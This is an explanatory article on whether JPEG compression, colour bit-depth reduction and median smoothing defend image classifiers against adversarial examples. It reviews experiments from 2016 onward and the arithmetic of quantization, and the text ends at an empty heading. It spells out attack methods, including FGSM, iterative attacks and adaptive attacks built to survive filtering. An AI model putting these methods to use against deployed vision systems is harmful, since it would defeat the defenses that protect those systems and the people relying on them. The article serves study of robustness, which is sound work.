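# JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and median smoothing as defenses against adversarial images

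## How compression, color rounding and smoothing change an image

JPEG compression shrinks image files, bit-depth reduction limits how many shades a pixel can take, and median smoothing removes specks. Starting in 2016, researchers also proposed these ordinary image-processing operations as defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier (a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list) gets the label wrong. Whoever runs the classifier first compresses, rounds or smooths every incoming image, hoping to remove the alteration but keep the subject recognizable. This input transformation takes little computation and doesn't require changing the classifier.

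Attackers who planned for the transformation soon got past the early defenses. People have since also used compression to remove the small changes that image owners add to keep AI models from learning from their pictures or editing them. Both results depend on how these operations affect small changes in pixel values, and simple arithmetic explains much of that effect.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

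*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an altered copy of a clean image that a model labels correctly. A person could not tell the copy from the original, but the model labels the copy wrongly. The effect depends on the direction of the change. Models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance.

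Attackers and defenders need a way to say how large a change is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three measures in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every difference, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

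An L∞ limit is also called the perturbation budget, ε. Papers usually give it in units of 1/255, or one gray level, because a standard image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, shifting every value by 2/255 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.008, far too small to notice, and an L2 distance of about 3. Turning three white pixels black gives about the same L2 distance, but the L∞ distance is 1, and the L0 distance is much smaller because only nine values change. Carlini and Wagner take no view on which measure best matches human perception, and say that none matches it perfectly.

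The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Let J(x, y) be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less sure of the correct label y for image x. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the model's score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight would change the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 150,528 weights, that change can be large even though the change to each pixel value is invisible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), on the hypothesis that neural networks behave enough like such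 sums to be vulnerable in the same way. They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for this hypothesis. One network in their tests misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A larger ε does not buy the attacker much. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate under FGSM stays at around 63% to 69% as ε goes from 2 to 32 gray levels, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The iterative version, I-FGSM (also called BIM, the basic iterative method), does better by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

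x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip[xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y))]

The clipping keeps every value within ε of the original image and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one gray level and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 10 steps at ε = 8. For a targeted attack, they replaced y with the chosen label and subtracted the gradient term, so that each step lowered the loss for that label.

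Other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces, steps toward the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for not reaching the target label. It tries different weights until it finds the smallest change that succeeds, and it has a version for each of the three measures.

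These methods change an image in very different ways. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran them on 100 ImageNet photographs against MobileNet, a compact classifier. The Carlini-Wagner rows below are for targeted attacks, with the next class in the list as the target.

| Attack | Success rate | Largest change, in gray levels | L2 distance | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
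| FGSM | 99% | 2 | 3.0 | 99% |
| I-FGSM (BIM) | 100% | 1 | 1.4 | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 99% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 85% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 7 | 0.7 | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 90% | 5 | 0.7 | 32% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 100% | 229 | 6.8 | 0.3% |

I-FGSM changes almost every pixel by a single gray level. The L0 attack changes only 0.3% of the pixels, but by almost the full range from black to white. An operation that removes one kind of change may have no effect on the other.

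### What the attacker knows

An attacker can target either the classifier alone or the classifier with its defense. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, write the first as C(x) and the second as C(JPEG(x, q)), where q is the compression quality. A static attacker computes the image against C(x), ignoring the compression, and submits it to the defended system. An adaptive attacker designs the image to fool C(JPEG(x, q)). A defense that stops every static attack can still fail against an adaptive one, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker produced it.

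Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense, a gray-box attacker knows the model but not the defense, and a black-box attacker does not fully know either. Papers use these terms differently. Carlini and Wagner use white-box access to mean having the network's architecture and all its parameters. Xu and colleagues use "white-box attack techniques" for their first tests, but their adversary has full access to the trained model and is unaware of the transformation, so the tests are gray-box under the definitions above. Kurakin and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker builds it without access to the model.

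Denying attackers access to a model gives it limited protection. An image that fools one model often fools another, a property called transferability, so an attacker can train a substitute model and attack that instead. This is why Carlini and Wagner consider it realistic, as well as cautious, to assume that the attacker has full access.

### JPEG, step by step

JPEG discards information that people are unlikely to miss. Shin and Song describe the reasoning for using it as a defense: the details it keeps for human vision might also be the ones a classifier needs, and the perturbation might be discarded with the rest. Whether this happens depends on JPEG's individual steps, which are defined in *Information Technology* (1992), a joint standard from the International Telecommunication Union and two other standards bodies.

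**Color conversion.** A pixel arrives as amounts of red, green and blue. The encoder converts these to one brightness value, Y, and two color values, Cb and Cr. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) gives the usual formulas, which can be written compactly as:

Y = 0.587 G + 0.299 R + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + 0.564 (B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713 (R − Y)

If red, green and blue all rise by one level, Y rises by one and the color values, Cb and Cr, don't change. If blue alone rises by one, Y rises by only 0.114 and Cb by 0.5.

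In **chroma subsampling**, the encoder usually halves the resolution of the color channels, Cb and Cr, in each direction, because people see finer detail in brightness than in color. The simplest method replaces each square of four values in a channel with their average. If a perturbation raises two of the four values and lowers the other two by the same amount, averaging removes it from the color channels before the encoder rounds any frequency coefficients.

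**Blocks and the cosine transform.** The encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, to center the range on zero. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient says how much of one spatial frequency the block contains, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. With s(x, y) for the value in column x and row y, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

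S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 positions, and C equals 1/√2 at frequency zero and 1 otherwise. No information has been lost so far, because the inverse transform recovers the block. The transform also preserves total size, meaning that the 64 coefficients have the same sum of squares as the 64 values.

**Quantization.** Now the encoder divides each coefficient by a quantization step Q(u, v) and rounds to the nearest whole number:

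round(S(u, v) / Q(u, v))

Dividing a coefficient of 37 by a step of 8 gives about 4.6, which rounds to 5. JPEG then compresses these whole numbers into a file losslessly, which doesn't affect the picture.

**Decoding.** The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step, so the 5 becomes 40, compared with 37 in the original. It applies the inverse transform, adds 128, and limits the results to the range 0 to 255. It then restores the color channels to full resolution and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

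What JPEG compression removes from an image depends almost entirely on the quantization step sizes. The JPEG standard includes a sample table of step sizes for brightness, derived from experiments on human perception. In the table, horizontal frequency rises from left to right and vertical frequency from top to bottom.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
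| **1** | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| **2** | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| **3** | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| **4** | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| **5** | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| **6** | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| **7** | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The standard offers this table only as an example, and the quality setting from 0 to 100 is a software convention. Debian's copy of *jcparam.c*, a file in the Independent JPEG Group's compression library, libjpeg, contains the rule for scaling the table. At quality Q, the library multiplies every entry in the table by 5000/Q percent if Q is below 50, and by 200 − 2Q percent otherwise. It rounds each result to a whole number, raises anything below 1 to 1, and by default caps the steps at 255. Quality 50 therefore leaves the table unchanged,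 and quality 75, the library's default, halves it. According to ITU, an image compressed with the halved table is usually almost indistinguishable from the original.

### Which changes survive JPEG

At JPEG quality 75, the quantization step for a gray image is 8 (16 × 50%) at the lowest frequency and 50 (99 × 50%, rounded up) at the highest.

If the attacker brightens a whole block by one gray level, the lowest DCT coefficient rises by ¼ × ½ × 64 = 8 and the other 63 stay the same. Eight is exactly one quantization step, so the coefficient always rounds to a whole number one higher than before, and the decoder returns the block with the full one-level increase.

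Suppose the attacker instead uses the same budget on a checkerboard, raising and lowering alternate pixels by one level. The squares of the 64 changes add up to 64, so no coefficient can change by more than 8. The highest-frequency coefficient changes the most, by about 6.6. If it was zero before, dividing 6.6 by 50 and rounding gives zero again. The other coefficients change too little to matter, so if the original block was flat, the decoder returns a flat block.

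Both perturbations have the same L∞ size, the same L2 size and the same L0 size. JPEG keeps one and erases the other.

The erasure also has a threshold. At ±4 gray levels the checkerboard moves the highest coefficient by 26.3, just over half a step, so it rounds to one full step and the decoder reads it as 50. By the L2 measure the pattern comes back about one and a half times as strong, and near the middle of the block it reaches ±12. The same arithmetic for other settings gives:

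| Quality | Lowest-frequency step | Highest-frequency step | Weakest checkerboard that survives on a flat block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | ±1 |
| 90 | 3 | 20 | ±2 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 | ±4 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 | ±8 |
| 25 | 32 | 198 | ±16 |
| 10 | 80 | 255 | ±20 |

Lowering the JPEG quality makes a slight brightening patchier across blocks without making it smaller on average. At quality 50 the lowest-frequency step is 16, so brightening a block by one level moves its coefficient by half a step. If the blocks' coefficients are spread evenly between rounding edges, the midpoints between neighboring rounded values, half the blocks cross an edge and come back two levels brighter. The other half do not change, so the average over the image is still one level. At quality 25, a quarter of the blocks become four levels brighter and the rest do not change.

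Rounding usually removes small changes to high-frequency coefficients, because in photographs most of these coefficients are close to zero, the middle of a rounding interval. The exceptions are in blocks with fine texture or sharp edges. For example, if the highest-frequency coefficient is already 20 and the rounding step is 50, adding 6.6 takes it past 25, and the decoder returns 50 instead of 0.

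Real perturbations fall somewhere between the flat shift and the checkerboard. If the signs in a ±1 pattern were random, each coefficient would typically move by about one unit. The smallest rounding step for brightness at quality 75 is 5, so few coefficients would round to a different value. An adaptive attacker, however, would choose the signs deliberately. Rounding also hinders gradient attacks because its slope is zero almost everywhere, but in 2017 attackers found substitutes for rounding that have a usable slope.

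### Rounding colors

Bit-depth reduction applies the same rounding directly to pixels. Ordinary images use 8 bits for each color value, or 256 levels. To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, Xu and colleagues compute

round(x(2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

Bit-depth reduction keeps pixel values on the same 0-to-1 scale, so the classifier needs no adjustment. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. With four bits, there are 16 levels spaced 1/15 (17/255) apart. Xu and colleagues found it hard to tell 4-bit color images from the originals by eye, but saw losses below four bits.

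In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Reducing an image to 4 bits merges each group of 17 neighboring gray levels into one, so a change of one or two levels ought to disappear.

Color rounding removes small adversarial changes from most pixels. If two neighboring levels are 85 and 102, a pixel at 100 rounds to 102, and it still does after the attacker adds 2. But rounding can enlarge the change in a pixel near the midpoint between levels, which here is 93.5. A pixel at 93 rounds down to 85, while the same pixel with 2 added rounds up to 102, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 17.

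Suppose pixel values are spread evenly across each interval of 17 levels, and the attacker's change does not depend on where in the interval a pixel lies. A change of 2/255 then pushes 2 pixels in 17, about 12%, across an interval edge. After rounding, each of those pixels changes by 17/255 and the rest do not change. The average change is 2/17 × 17/255 = 2/255, the same as before rounding, but the L2 size of the perturbation grows to almost three times its original value.

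The average matters because a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, begins by computing weighted sums over small patches of pixels. In a sum over many pixels, the scattered jumps of 17 add up to roughly the same total as the uniform shifts of 2, plus some noise. The effect of a change smaller than the rounding interval therefore does not necessarily vanish. Rounding may still help against a static attacker, because a deep network is not one big sum and the noise can disturb an attack that only just succeeded.

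Rounding reliably erases only small changes to pixel values that lie far from a rounding threshold. Scanned digits are mostly black and white, so their values cluster near 0 or 1. One-bit rounding has its only threshold at 0.5, so a perturbation of 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white. Similarly, 4-bit rounding erases any change of up to 8 gray levels to a pure white patch in a photograph. But Xu and colleagues point out that an image made of the values 0.49 and 0.51 looks uniformly gray to a person, and that one-bit rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

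### Median smoothing

A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window: sort them and take the middle one. Here is a 3 by 3 window around a pixel that an attacker has turned white:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 54 | 53 |
| 55 | **255** | 51 |
| 50 | 56 | 52 |

In order, the values are 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56 and 255. The fifth is 53, so the filter replaces 255 with 53. A mean filter would have produced 75 and left a visible smudge. The median does not depend on how extreme an outlier is, so the filter removes isolated black and white specks well while keeping the edges of objects sharp. It suits the L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount. However, an attacker who can alter five of the nine pixels in a window can control the median.

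A larger window smooths the image more. Xu and colleagues used windows of 2 by 2 and 3 by 3, and mirrored the image at its borders so that every window was full. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and they used the larger. They also tried non-local means, a smoothing method that searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them, on the assumption that noise differs from patch to patch and cancels out. They used these filters and bit-depth reduction mainly to detect attacks, by comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and processed images.

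The median gives a weaker guarantee against small changes to every pixel. Adding 2 to all nine values in a window raises the median by 2, so a uniform shift passes through the filter, as it does through JPEG at quality 75. A 3 by 3 filter also leaves the checkerboard unchanged on a flat area, although this is the pattern that JPEG removes most easily. A window centered on a raised pixel contains five raised pixels and four lowered ones, so the median is the raised value. The counts reverse when the window is centered on a lowered pixel. A 2 by 2 window contains two of each, and the filter keeps the larger value, which brightens the whole area uniformly by ε.

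## The first JPEG experiments, 2016 and 2017

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. A photograph combines several simpler changes, so they also tested brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG compression one at a time. They were studying how well attacks survive, but their JPEG measurements also show how well compression might work as a defense.

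### How often a transformation undoes an attack

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a measure called the destruction rate. Take the images that a model labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. The destruction rate is the share of them that the model labels correctly again after a transformation T:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)]

Here X is a clean image, X_adv is its adversarial version, and C equals 1 if the model labels an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those. If compression restores the correct label on 45 of the 60, the destruction rate is 75%. The rate doesn't count errors that compression itself causes, so it would still be 75% if compression also made the model mislabel some of the 20 images on which the attack had failed.

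Kurakin and colleagues ran the tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, a classifier from Google, at ε = 16. Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, they used a version of I-FGSM that targets the label the model considers least likely. They plotted a JPEG curve for each attack, at qualities from 10 to 100, but reported a single range for blur, noise and JPEG together, saying that destruction rates for the iterative attacks could reach 80% to 90%. After transformation, FGSM images remained adversarial most often and least-likely-class images least often. No transformation undid every attack, and compressing an image several times had about the same effect as compressing it once.

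The photograph test gives exact figures for each attack, from 102 randomly chosen images per attack at ε = 16:

| Attack | Accuracy on the digital image | Accuracy on the photograph | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| I-FGSM, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on the digital images was the least effective after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtler patterns, which a transformation disturbs more easily. The destruction rate does not count correct answers lost through photographing. In the FGSM row, photographing undid one attack in eight, but accuracy stayed the same because the model lost about as many correct answers as it regained.

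Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, also used Inception v3 and 1,000 ImageNet images, and measured accuracy after JPEG separately for FGSM and I-FGSM. They compressed each adversarial image until it differed from its uncompressed version by a chosen amount, rather than using a fixed quality setting. They measured this difference as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a lower number means a larger difference. The second column below gives each PSNR as a root-mean-square change in gray levels.

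| PSNR after JPEG | Typical change made by JPEG | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | I-FGSM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0 | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 31 dB | 7 | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 28 dB | 10 | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 25 dB | 14 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 23 dB | 18 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

Compression can't fully undo a perturbation larger than the change it makes to the image. FGSM at ε = 20 moves nearly every value by 20 levels, more than even the heaviest compression tested does, and accuracy stays low at every setting. At ε = 5, all four settings change the image enough to undo the perturbation in principle, but the heaviest one lowers accuracy, presumably because it also damages the subject of the image. Aydemir and colleagues attribute the gains to JPEG's suppression of high frequencies, but they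 tested compression only as a whole, and the relative sizes of the perturbation and the compression change explain much of the pattern on their own.

### JPEG at quality 75 on ImageNet

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy worked independently of Kurakin's group on *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016). They kept the JPEG quality at 75 and varied the size of the perturbation. Their classifier was OverFeat, a 2013 network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, which its developers had trained on ImageNet.

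"A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images" (2016) used every image in the ImageNet validation set, with the shorter side scaled to 256 pixels and the center cropped to 221 by 221. It applied FGSM at ε = 1, 5 or 10, compressed the result as a JPEG and ran OverFeat on each version. The attack did not take the compression into account.

Besides accuracy, Dziugaite and colleagues recorded the top-label probability, which is the probability OverFeat gives an altered image for the label it had ranked first on the clean one. That label need not be correct. On one photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, OverFeat gave "agama" a probability of 0.99. After FGSM at ε = 1 it gave "rock crab" 0.93 and "agama" 0.00006, and after compression "agama" was back at 0.96. The averages over the validation set recovered less completely:

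| Image given to OverFeat | Accuracy | Mean top-label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58% | 0.61 |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 23% | 0.13 |
| FGSM, ε = 1, then JPEG | 48% | 0.41 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 11% | 0.04 |
| FGSM, ε = 5, then JPEG | 26% | 0.17 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 9% | 0.04 |
| FGSM, ε = 10, then JPEG | 17% | 0.04 |
| FGSM, ε = 1, plus shuffled JPEG changes | 7% | 0.06 |

At ε = 1, JPEG compression recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. It recovered 15 of 47 points at ε = 5 and only 8 of 49 at ε = 10. Compression itself caused part of the remaining loss at ε = 1, since it also lowered the average top-label probability on clean images.

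This decline is unsurprising given how JPEG rounds. At quality 75, a random ±1 pattern changes few of the rounded DCT coefficients, but a random ±10 pattern typically moves each coefficient by about 10. That is more than half the rounding step for 23 of the 64 frequencies, all lower frequencies, so even a coefficient that started at zero would often round to a nonzero value. FGSM's signs are not random, but the same half-step threshold applies.

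### The "JPG subspace" and the shuffling test

Dziugaite and colleagues gave a geometric reason why JPEG might help. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and training places almost no constraint on how a network behaves on the rest. They supposed that adversarial examples lie outside this "data subspace". Nobody knows how to project an image back onto it, but nearly all image datasets consist of JPEG files, so the set of JPEG images, which they called the "JPG subspace", contains the natural images in those datasets. Compressing an adversarial image moves it back into this larger set. If the perturbation is roughly perpendicular to the set, compression should remove it and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

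The results at ε = 1 are compatible with this idea, but those at ε = 5 and 10 are evidence against it as a general explanation. The set-up also poses a difficulty, because scaling and cropping shift an image off the 8-by-8 grid of its original JPEG file. The clean images were therefore probably outside the JPG subspace too when OverFeat processed them. That would fit the drop in top-label probability when Dziugaite and colleagues compressed clean images.

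Researchers tested whether JPEG compression helps only because it adds a little noise, in which case any noise of the same size would disrupt the attack. They took the difference between each adversarial image before and after compression, shuffled its values at random across the image, and added the shuffled version to the adversarial image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, whereas real compression had raised it to 48%.

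The test shows that noise of this size is not enough by itself, but it is weaker evidence that JPEG specifically removes the perturbation. JPEG's changes tend to cluster around edges and texture, where they harm recognition less, and shuffling spreads them over smooth areas as well. Adding the same shuffled noise to clean images would have shown how much of the drop to 7% came from the noise alone.

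Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that JPEG was "far from a solution", since even their largest perturbations were barely visible. They said they did not understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations, and suggested examining the DCT coefficients of adversarial images to find out.

### Vaccination and voting

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) were more optimistic in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*. They varied the JPEG quality and then retrained the classifier to handle compressed images. They used two datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 classes, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has images of 43 kinds of sign, which they rescaled to 48 by 48 pixels. They trained a small convolutional network on each dataset and attacked it with FGSM and DeepFool.

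Lowering the JPEG quality at first made both attacks less successful. Below some point their success rates rose again, probably because JPEG's own distortions began to make the network misclassify images. The lightest compression brought the sharpest improvement. On CIFAR-10, saving DeepFool's images at quality 100 undid a large share of the attacks.

Quality 100 sets every quantization step to 1, so it hardly alters the DCT coefficients. Das and colleagues pointed out that their encoder still reduced the resolution of the color channels (chroma subsampling) and suggested that DeepFool puts much of its perturbation there. They did not report a run without subsampling, which would have tested this directly. Another possible cause is rounding, since a JPEG encoder normally takes whole-number pixel values and saving the image removes any fractional changes. DeepFool stops almost as soon as the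 label changes, so either effect could restore the original label.

Das and colleagues then retrained the network on compressed clean images, with no adversarial examples, and called this "vaccinating" it. They first retrained the original network on images at quality 100, then retrained the result at quality 90, and so on down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks did best on images near its own quality. The network trained at quality 20, for instance, did best of all on quality-20 images and worst on quality-100 images. Adversarial images made for the original network still fooled the vaccinated ones to some extent, but less as the training images became more compressed.

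Finally, they combined the nine networks in an ensemble. It compresses each image at nine JPEG quality levels, runs every network on every version, and outputs the label with the most votes out of 81.

| Test images | Original network, no compression | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.02 (about 5/255) | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
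| GTSRB, clean | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| GTSRB, FGSM, ε = 0.08 (about 20/255) | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| GTSRB, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

These figures are much better than OverFeat's, and the ensemble was also slightly more accurate on clean images. Das (2017), summarizing the work in *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, called compression a "model agnostic defense", meaning that it works with any network. Vaccination is less convenient because it requires nine rounds of retraining and 81 classifications per image.

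The main weakness of this comparison is that Das and colleagues made the adversarial images against the original network, which is not part of the ensemble. The table therefore shows how well nine related networks resist images designed for a tenth network. In a separate test they attacked the vaccinated networks one at a time, and each time most of the others kept much of their accuracy. They never attacked the ensemble as a whole or included the compression in the attack.

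Das and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the scheme. They said the defender could switch to another combination of JPEG qualities and quickly build a new ensemble. That helps only if an image designed to fool one combination fails against the next, which they did not test. They later developed the approach into a randomized defense called SHIELD.

### Are adversarial changes mainly high-frequency?

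Das and colleagues, and later Aydemir and colleagues, attributed JPEG's success to its removal of high frequencies. This explanation depends on attacks working mainly through fine detail, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. Later researchers examined perturbations directly, much as Dziugaite and colleagues had suggested, and found that whether attacks work this way varies with the dataset, the network and the attack.

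Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is similar to I-FGSM but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Against an ordinarily trained network, PGD's perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, so these perturbations look high-frequency by comparison. Against a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), the perturbations shifted toward low frequencies and resembled natural images.

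The frequencies that matter also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues measured which DCT frequencies in a PGD perturbation most affected a network's output. These were high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, even without adversarial training. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) had reported that attackers mainly use high-frequency components, but Maiya and colleagues object that its analysis relied on CIFAR-10.

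They conclude that the frequency content of adversarial examples depends on the dataset. They checked this with a second network, other image sizes and an L2 attack, but both networks were convolutional. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a network's own frequency bias also matters, and that attacks on a network biased toward low frequencies produce lower-frequency perturbations. This fits what Yin and colleagues saw after adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) again found that ordinarily trained models rely less on high frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

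Another way to test the premise is to filter out the high frequencies and see whether the attack still works. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, did this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They started with heavily blurred adversarial images and gradually restored the higher frequencies. For ordinary convolutional networks, accuracy peaked at around 40% as image detail returned, then fell to zero as the perturbation's higher frequencies returned. The perturbation's low frequencies alone did almost no harm. For vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, the low and middle frequencies did reduce accuracy, so removing fine detail should help them less.

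Evidence from newer systems also supports the premise. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that its internal representation of adversarial images changed abruptly as a filter removed middle and high frequencies. The representations of clean images and images with random noise stayed stable under the same filter. *FeatureLens* (2025), a method for detecting adversarial examples, uses unusual high-frequency energy as one of its warning signs.

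All of these filtering results describe perturbations from attackers who had no reason to avoid high frequencies. Blurring and JPEG compression helped against some attacks, and researchers took this as proof that the attacks were high-frequency. Maiya and colleagues also dispute that inference. Removing low frequencies instead can't settle the question, because they also carry much of what a network needs to recognize the subject. Maiya and colleagues' claim that most of the early experiments used only CIFAR-10 is less convincing, since Dziugaite's and Kurakin's groups both used ImageNet.

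The frequencies an attacker could use matter more for a defense than the ones a standard attack uses. Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to images, one frequency at a time, and found that an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some of these patterns cut accuracy below 30% without any search for the most harmful change. Yin and colleagues argued that an attacker who searched the low frequencies would easily find errors, and that nobody should expect JPEG to withstand such an attacker.

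Tests of attacks restricted to certain frequencies support this. Maiya and colleagues limited PGD to chosen DCT frequencies, although taking the sign of the gradient let some of the perturbation spread to other frequencies. On the larger datasets, they found that low-frequency perturbations could be invisible to people, contrary to an earlier claim that they would be easy to see. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted PGD at ε = 8/255 on models that answer questions about images, and all three were highly effective.

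An attacker may not need to impose a frequency limit. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that alters an image's compact code inside a generative model, then decodes the altered code into pixels. The decoder produces smooth, structured changes concentrated near the lowest frequencies, where JPEG's rounding steps are generally smallest.

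## Feature squeezing: color rounding and median smoothing as a detector, 2017

Xu and colleagues used two operations simpler than JPEG, color rounding and smoothing. They argued that image formats allow far more distinct images than anyone needs to recognize an object, which gives an attacker room to search for one that the model gets wrong. A filter that maps many similar images to the same image leaves the attacker fewer images to search. They called this feature squeezing.

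Rounding a color pixel to 4 bits per channel reduces its possible colors from about 16.8 million to 4,096. The number of possible images shrinks by this factor once for each pixel.

But however many harmful images the filter eliminates, an attacker needs only one that remains within reach. Rounding can also enlarge a change that crosses a rounding threshold. Xu and colleagues offered the argument as an intuition and named two conditions that experiments can test. Squeezing must reverse the effect of an adversarial change, and it must hardly affect the model's output on clean images.

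### Earlier filter tests

Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues had already tried such filters for the opposite purpose in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (2017). They wanted to use adversarial images to build CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. A filter that restored the correct label would let a program solve the puzzle. They posted a first version of the paper in March 2016, about a year before feature squeezing appeared.

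The experiments used adversarial versions of 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. On MNIST, turning every pixel black or white at the midpoint undid 95% of the changes made by a slow optimization attack and 97.6% of those made by FGSM. A median filter with a 5-by-5 window undid 62.7% and 55.2%, respectively. On ImageNet, where thresholding doesn't work in general, the same median filter restored the true label for 16.2% of the optimization attack's images and 60.81% of FGSM's.

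Osadchy and colleagues then made perturbations that the median filter could not remove. Their program attacked an image, applied the filter, and checked whether the network now classified it correctly. If it did, the program increased the perturbation and repeated the attack. The median filter restored the correct classification for none of the 1,000 ImageNet images made this way, and none of six other filters did so for more than 0.3%. This adaptive attack came before most of the work on median smoothing as a defense.

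### Accuracy after squeezing

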